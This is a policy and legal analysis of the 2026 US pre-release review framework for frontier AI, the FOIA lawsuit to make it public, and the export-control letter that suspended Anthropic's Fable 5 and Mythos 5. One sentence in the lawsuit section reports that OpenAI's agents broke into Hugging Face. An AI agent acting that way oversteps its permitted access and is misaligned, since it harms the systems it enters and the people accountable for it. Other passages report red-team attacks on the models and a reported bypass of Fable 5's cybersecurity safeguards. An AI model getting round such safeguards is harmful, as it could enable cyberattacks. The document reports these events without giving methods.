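The best evidence of what "voluntary" means in practice predates the framework. On 25 June, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Gold's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the restriction, hoping it would lead to a public launch.

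OpenAI's announcement the next day described the preview's participants as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman had gone further in a memo to his staff, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". That would mean OpenAI needed the government's permission to serve each customer, rather than just telling it who they were. The memo reached the public second-hand, through the technology news site The Information, but it is probably the better guide to the arrangement because Altman was explaining the decision to people who would have to carry it out.

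Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the company also said that the government should not decide access to new models this way in the long run. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", a phrase that the Center for American Progress treats as evidence of a licensing system. OpenAI launched the model the next day, thirteen days after the preview began.

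It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and their timing, two weeks before the preview, is consistent with that. But a source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic took its models offline. The cooperation therefore began before the threat, though the threat may have led OpenAI to accept a stricter limit.

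A clearer test would be a case in which a developer declined a request and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, but one could exist, since nobody has to disclose who takes part. In July, the Congressional Research Service raised the concern that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out. Critics have so far mostly made the opposite complaint, that developers would risk too much by staying out.

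Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would turn into involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay on his site Hyperdimensional, he argued that this was now happening and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He notes that the essay does not represent OpenAI's views. He also thought that officials without a safety standard would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos, but they cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks and let Anthropic's models return, all before the framework was due. These approvals do not refute his complaint about unknown requirements, because the government never published the standard that the models had met. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico that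 PYMNTS relayed.

### Customer lists and GOLD EAGLE

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose who received their most powerful models first. Anthropic selected the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have access.

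A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies and that participation in its tests is voluntary. The official added that companies still decide the timing and scale of a release, according to a summary of the CNBC report in the Romanian Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*.

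The two accounts conflict less than the coverage suggested. The sources were talking about who gets early access, while the official was talking mainly about releases. Under the order, the government helps choose trusted partners, so it could hold a veto over the list of early users and still truthfully say that it does not approve public launches. The denial is harder to reconcile with GPT-5.6. By Altman's account, officials approved individual customers and OpenAI delayed its public launch at their request. If OpenAI had been free to launch whenever it liked, it would not have needed their approval. Officials could reply that OpenAI chose to wait, and no public document contradicts that.

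CNBC's report also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. Section 2 of the order called for one. Models such as Mythos can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and several companies may find the same flaw in the same software. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure join voluntarily.

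None of these tasks involves deciding who may use a model. But a source told CNBC that GOLD EAGLE would put the White House in charge of approving access, and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority over frontier AI". Coordinating scanning and approving access might merge, since a body that coordinates scanning needs to know who has the scanning tools. Still, the claim about GOLD EAGLE rests on one unnamed person's description of a programme that was only days old.

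Early access greatly helps a company repair its own systems and get ahead of competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership in the trusted partner programme might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Because no criteria have been published, outsiders can't tell whether officials are choosing hospitals and power companies for security reasons or rewarding political friends. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, and nobody outside finds out. It has no evidence that anything similar has happened.

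### The argument over keeping it secret

The administration has said little in public about why it won't release the framework. Mitchell's sources cited national security and the fact that the document is still evolving.

National security is a good reason to withhold parts of the framework. A description of where the government keeps unreleased models and how it guards them would help anyone trying to steal one. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order supports his distinction, because it uses the word "classified" in the provision on the benchmark but not in the one on the framework.

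The second reason also has some force, because officials who expect to revise a process every few months may fear that companies will hold them to an early version, or that critics will attack ideas they have already dropped. Some people at the August meeting thought the companies had received little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology. But agencies routinely publish drafts and revise published rules. Frequent changes also make it more useful to have a public version with a date on it, particularly for companies working from memory.

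Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is awkward for a voluntary framework because the government gains little by hiding its general terms from companies that might accept it. If the framework works as a rule in practice, the arguments for publishing law apply to it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, said that the framework "shapes access to the most advanced AI models" and that blocking its release was disappointing. She also wants to move oversight of these models to a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

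The framework has critics across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules for AI, said that a rulebook for protecting the public would not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned when Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the best American ones that the United States could lose the AI race if "we bog ourselves down".

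Smaller developers have the most practical complaint. Those that weren't invited on 4 August don't know what the government expects, and would have to start preparing later than OpenAI or Google if one of their models reached the frontier. Companies that release open-weight models told Nolan they couldn't tell whether they were allowed to submit their models. Being left out spares them the work and delay of a review, which may help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", even though the government has published no such approval. A short public statement of which models qualify would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing any test questions.

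### Open questions at the end of 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In it, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks partly answer the first two questions but give almost no answer to the third.

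The third question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models. The order's nondisclosure rules are conditions on the US government's own access, so they seem designed to protect the developer, not to stop it from showing the model to others. But a foreign institute might count as a trusted partner, in which case it would need the US government's agreement and might have to wait until the thirty days were over. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. Altman said in September that it was important to work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which suggests that OpenAI did not think it had accepted a ban on showing its models to foreign institutes.

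Others have tried to obtain the framework's text. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for its release. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A later lawsuit over the framework was also brought under FOIA.

By December the administration was more open about a separate agreement. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, and the White House announced what they had agreed, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and would aim to have an independent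 committee of its board review its compliance. CNA's report does not mention the review framework. The auditors are to examine the companies, and the announced milestones do not require them to check how the government chooses trusted partners or decides that a model is covered.

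## The lawsuit to make the review framework public

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sued for the text of the review framework, which the White House had declined to publish. It has not obtained any pages so far, but it has obtained the government's list of the records being withheld, which is better evidence than most of the leaks.

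*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064) is a FOIA suit in the federal district court in Washington. FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency must make a reasonable search and release what it finds, unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. When an agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the judge considers the question afresh. The agency must justify what it withholds, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case.

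### From the request to the injunction motion

On 7 August 2026, three days after White House staff went over the framework with companies, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House; the Office of Science and Technology Policy; the Treasury; and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The group asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. For each, it also asked which companies were taking part and what the legal authority was.

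Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite the request, which would move it up the queue. FOIA allows this when a requester mainly works to inform the public and there is some urgency about doing so. Agencies have ten days to decide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says that only ONCD answered in time. ONCD said it would need more than twenty days because of "limited resources". This is plausible, since the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, although it had received only 13 new ones.

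The group sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order to prevent harm that a final judgment would come too late to repair. In its proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September, the day the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire. The Act protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to renew the Act.

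Judges have occasionally granted such motions. In 2006 the same court set a deadline for processing records about President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, so that the records could inform congressional hearings. But such an injunction mainly makes an agency answer sooner. Protect Democracy's proposed order covered only "non-exempt" records, so even if the judge had signed it, the government could have withheld the framework and given its reasons.

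### Who says the secrecy harms them

Under FOIA, a requester can get a record without showing harm but must show harm to get an injunction. Protect Democracy therefore filed statements from outsiders, which are listed in its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The outsiders include the technology investor Tom Chavez, the California state senator Josh Becker and Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press.

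The group's lawyers cited the statements as evidence that some decisions could not wait. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and could easily duplicate or contradict them. Investors were making irreversible commitments without being able to read the rules that applied. An investor in a small AI developer, for example, would want to know whether a federal review might delay the company's first product. Journalists could not explain the rules to their readers without seeing them.

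Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) adds several other groups. Businesses can't tell whether their suppliers have privileged access to a model, and open-source developers have no visible way to become trusted partners. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two independent organisations published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but safety researchers working on the problem don't know whether the government's review tests for it. They may repeat the government's work, or leave a gap because they assume the government has covered it.

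Some of these harms may not persuade a judge, since legislators can vote without the framework and investors often have to guess what regulators will do. A company that lost business because officials gave its competitor a model first would have a more concrete complaint, but it might never learn about the competitor's early access because the partner list is secret.

### What the index shows

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It now wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release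 any part of them.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. If that agreement covered only what the agencies would look for, the government could refuse to release the information without violating it.

The government also sent a Vaughn index, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the exemption it claims. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Without an index, requesters would have to argue about records they knew nothing about. Bot Mutiny describes the entries as follows:

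| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages are the most revealing entry. All are e-mails except one letter from the Commerce Department, and they identify partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", in Bot Mutiny's words. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes. It seems that developers send officials the names of customers and officials reply with the ones they have cleared.

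This closely matches Sam Altman's "customer by customer" account of the GPT-5.6 preview. It doesn't prove that a developer had to wait for an answer. However, the first message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished writing the framework for doing so.

The index has no entry for the GOLD EAGLE terms. Companies may have joined without signing anything, or another agency may hold the documents. FOIA requires only a reasonable search, so to win on this point Protect Democracy would need evidence that the agencies had failed to look somewhere obvious. Showing that such terms ought to exist would not be enough.

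### Can the framework be classified?

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Protect Democracy had assumed that the framework was unclassified, because Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmark and because an unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the administration wouldn't "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The group was confident enough to write in its complaint that it did not seek classified information, and the government can now cite that statement against it.

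The wording of the order doesn't settle the matter, because an official with classification authority can classify any document that meets the tests in Executive Order 13526, whether or not another order mentions it. Axios also noted that the June order doesn't require the government to publish the framework.

The government also did not necessarily lose the exemption by showing the text to companies. Officials may share classified information with cleared company employees, and even showing it to outsiders does not make it public. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs that American diplomats had shown to members of the UN Security Council.

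The date of classification may cause the government more trouble. If officials classified the framework on 31 July, the official's remark three days later was at best careless, and the government should be able to explain how the people at the August meeting were cleared to read it. If they classified it after the FOIA request arrived, Executive Order 13526 required a stricter procedure, in which each document is classified individually under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official.

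The claimed level of harm is also surprising. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is close to the definition of Top Secret, which requires "exceptionally grave damage", and few people would expect a Top Secret document at a staff-level meeting with industry. But Axios reported that companies were working from memory, which they would have to do if officials didn't let them keep copies.

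The government's best answer depends on what the seven pages contain. They may include the security arrangements for unreleased models, or what the reviewers look for. Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece, suggested that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new models. That could help it with both cyberattacks and defence, and it would want to keep such uses private. The government also has a reasonable case for withholding the partner list, which would show which hospitals had access to unreleased models. A spy hoping to steal one would probably find it easier to break into a small hospital than into OpenAI. Goitein found that courts almost never overturn a classification.

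It is harder to believe that all seven pages are dangerous to release. The public order already describes the thirty-day limit and the trusted partners, so repeating those terms would reveal nothing. Even the campaigners' letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. FOIA lets a judge read disputed records in private, which would not take long with a document this short. Protect Democracy's most realistic hope is therefore a redacted version.

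### Exemptions for information from companies

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose expiry Protect Democracy had given as a reason to hurry. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. Cyber threat indicators are signs of an attack, such as the signature of a malicious program, and defensive measures are ways of stopping one.

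This exemption appeals to the government because officials don't have to prove that disclosure would do harm. But officials wrote the framework themselves, so it is not obviously something that anyone shared with them. A list of customers is also not obviously a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The government could argue that giving a power company early access to a model is a defensive measure, but that would be a very broad reading of the definition.

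Exemption 4 fits the partner messages better. It protects confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. Most companies keep their customer lists private, and the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information kept private by its owner counts as confidential, at least if the government has promised confidentiality.

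Protect Democracy could reply that a list of *approved* customers is different, because the approval came from the government. A federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). It held that the central bank could not use Exemption 4 to hide the names of banks that had received emergency loans, because the decision to lend was not information obtained from the borrowers. The ruling doesn't bind the court in Washington, but the comparison is a good one. Even so, Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three exemptions to get the messages.

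### Working law

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that an opponent could not obtain in an ordinary lawsuit. These include drafts, recommendations, confidential legal advice and some communications with the president. Officials might not speak frankly if they expected their advice to become public.

The exemption does not cover an agency's "working law", meaning the rules and policies it applies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court reasoned that the public has little need to see arguments that officials considered and dropped, but a strong interest in the reasons for the policy they adopted. Without this limit, an agency could keep a programme's rules secret by calling them internal memoranda.

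The framework looks very much like working law. The White House called it complete, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement. It also may not count as an internal document, since officials shared it with companies that have their own interests to protect. Reports differ on when officials shared it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback on a draft before the August meeting, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had yet to see any details.

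The government might argue that the 31 July text was still a draft because companies later proposed changes, but this would contradict its announcement. A stronger argument would be that a voluntary framework is not law. However, working law includes the policies an agency follows in dealing with the public, even if they impose no legal duty.

The presidential communications privilege is more useful to the government because it can cover final documents, but it also has limits. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified directive that President Obama had circulated widely among agencies. The judge objected to the idea of a president governing through secret law. A framework that companies have seen has been shared more widely than that directive, because it has gone outside the government.

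None of this would help Protect Democracy against Exemption 1. The working-law doctrine exists because Exemption 5 protects the process of making a decision, which needs much less protection once officials have decided. Exemption 1 protects national security, and a final rule can reveal as much to an enemy as a draft can. So even if Protect Democracy convinces the judge that the framework is secret law, the government could still withhold it.

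The draft executive order is a much stronger candidate for Exemption 5. It dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and it includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is", but FOIA doesn't guarantee that right. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the appeals court in Washington let the government withhold an opinion the Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI, because the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy.

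The government cites this draft as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The four agencies apparently found no finished legal opinion on either programme.

### What a victory would produce

The documents Bot Mutiny reviewed in early November contained no ruling on the exemptions, and there does not appear to have been one since.

If Protect Democracy won completely, it would receive 60 pages. The framework might show how officials define a covered model, whether developers' own staff lose access during the review, and whether developers can share models with foreign governments. The messages would name at least some of the trusted partners, so outsiders could check the list for favouritism.

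Even if the lawsuit succeeds, the public would not see the benchmark or the threshold, which Protect Democracy did not request. FOIA covers only existing records, so if nobody wrote down the criteria for choosing partners, there is nothing to release. The framework's text would be out of date if officials have revised it since July, and it would not show what happens to a developer that says no.

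Other records are outside this lawsuit. Of the three agencies responsible for the framework under the June order, Protect Democracy sued only the Treasury. It did not sue the Justice Department, which may hold more legal advice. The White House Office, where the president's closest advisers work, is not subject to FOIA, and the Office of the National Cyber Director does not process requests for that office's records, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page.

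Winning the lawsuit would not cancel the framework or add anyone to the partner list. An organisation that officials had left off the list would need a separate claim, such as one under section 552(a)(1) that an unpublished rule had adversely affected it.

Congress may get the framework's text sooner than Protect Democracy, because agencies can't use FOIA's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Those committees will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. The White House could still resist by claiming executive privilege, and a committee that received a classified framework could not simply publish it.

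## The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter that put export controls on its two most capable models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide that evening. The pre-release review is at least formally voluntary, but Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. Reporters obtained the letter within days, so outsiders know far more about its wording than about the framework's. They know little about the evidence behind the letter.

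### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had also approved the release.

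Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Its main instruction was that, "until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

That term broadly covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the ban applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa could no longer use a model she had helped build. The letter left Americans free to use both models, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, though its statement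 that evening mentions no deadline, and it later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Over the next few days, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June.

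On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He had decided there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He also wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

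Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but Axios, which saw the letter, did not list them. The government's index in the Protect Democracy lawsuit includes one Commerce Department letter identifying trusted partners, which may well be the one Axios saw.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces another post, in which he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This seems to conflict with the White House official's denial in July that the government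 approves releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Why the government acted

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters reported this risk as his basis for the restrictions, while Bloomberg reported that he had given no basis. Both descriptions are fair, because he named a type of risk but gave no facts to suggest it was likely.

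David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". If Amazon was the partner, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

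Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only "verbal evidence", but the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

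Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is its most useful argument, because anyone with access to both models could test it. But the comparison covers only the report Anthropic had read. Officials may have seen a more serious demonstration that they have not published.

The two sides also differ on whether Anthropic had any warning. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. Reuters reported that the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the letter, in which case Anthropic may have had only hours to respond. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), when officials first raised their concerns and whether they gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They sent him twelve questions in all and offered to hear the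 answers in a classified meeting.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee about the decision. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He did not describe its findings. The government had taken part in testing Fable 5 before the launch, so officials apparently changed their minds within three days. A new bypass could justify that, but outsiders would need to see the results of both the pre-launch tests and the later evaluation to judge.

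### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this mainly through published regulations. An exporter can usually work out whether it needs a licence by looking up its product and the destination.

BIS can use an is-informed letter to require one company to get a licence for a stated activity, without going through the published list. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and wilful violations of the Act carry up to twenty years in prison. The government keeps these letters private, but Anthropic announced its letter within hours, apparently without breaking any rule. A company that receives an is-informed letter may therefore be in a better position than one under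 a gag order, because it can at least ask for public support.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two powers. The first is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries. The second is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

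Both have weaknesses as a basis for this letter. The regulation covers named countries such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban based on that worry.

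The statute applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public notice. The House members asked whether that had happened. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. Even if that is true of letters in general, it may not answer the members' question about emerging technologies. Under the process he described, the government can impose a licence requirement with less internal review than it needs to grant a licence.

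The ban on foreign staff relies on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for a blueprint, because an engineer who has studied one can take the knowledge home. Its rationale is less clear for a chatbot, because asking it a question may not give the user comparable knowledge.

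### Earlier letters about chips

Until 2026 the best-known letters concerned computer chips. In August 2022 Nvidia told its investors that the government now required a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The government cited a similar risk of diversion to military users. Within days it let Nvidia continue the work in China needed to finish developing the H100, much as Lutnick later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. That October the Commerce Department published a general rule with numerical thresholds for chip performance.

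This sequence was fairly typical. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the letters as frequent precursors to broader public restrictions. A letter can stop shipments while officials write the rule, so customers can't stockpile in the meantime. Once the rule is public, every chip company can read it and see how it is affected.

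The closest precedent to Anthropic's case may be a set of letters from May 2025 that restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The department withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. Like the Anthropic letter, they concerned software and led to no published rule, but they restricted sales to only one country and applied to several competing suppliers.

The letter to Anthropic named a single developer and applied everywhere, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented. It gave no performance threshold, so OpenAI or Google could not use it to tell whether their own models were at risk. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary classification already in the regulations for items that BIS has not yet placed on its main list. Once BIS had identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control under that classification. The control would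 apply to every developer whose model had those features, and BIS would not have to describe any particular bypass.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law developed around things that cross borders. When someone in Paris uses Claude, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein therefore distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

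The weights, or trained parameters, fit export law most easily, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, though the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. However, Anthropic does not send the weights to its customers, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model, and eventually drive away the foreign talent that American AI companies depend on.

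Controls on outputs would target dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gave a foreign user such information, the answer might itself be an export. This theory addresses what officials fear, but it does not match the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never specified which controlled items their answers would help someone build. Banning all access to prevent a few answers can be justified only if Anthropic's filters don't work, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

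Lutnick's legal position is weakest on access, which is what he restricted. Under three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think BIS already had it.

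The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. If a competitor can extract much of a model's value by using it, the distinction between using a model and receiving it begins to look artificial. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. BIS has also taken the view that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. Distillation is probably a larger risk than the reverse engineering that BIS had in mind, but that is an argument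 for changing the regulation.

Other laws would not have given the government an easier route. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services, but the statute that grants those powers exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

### The case for the power

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) gives the argument for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Loveless, an export lawyer, could add that Congress expected officials to act quickly. The interim-controls provision lists telling a person that they need a licence as an example of what the department may do. If a dangerous bypass is circulating, a rule that takes six months to write is useless, and a public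 explanation could teach attackers how to use the bypass. The government can also reverse a letter quickly, as it did here.

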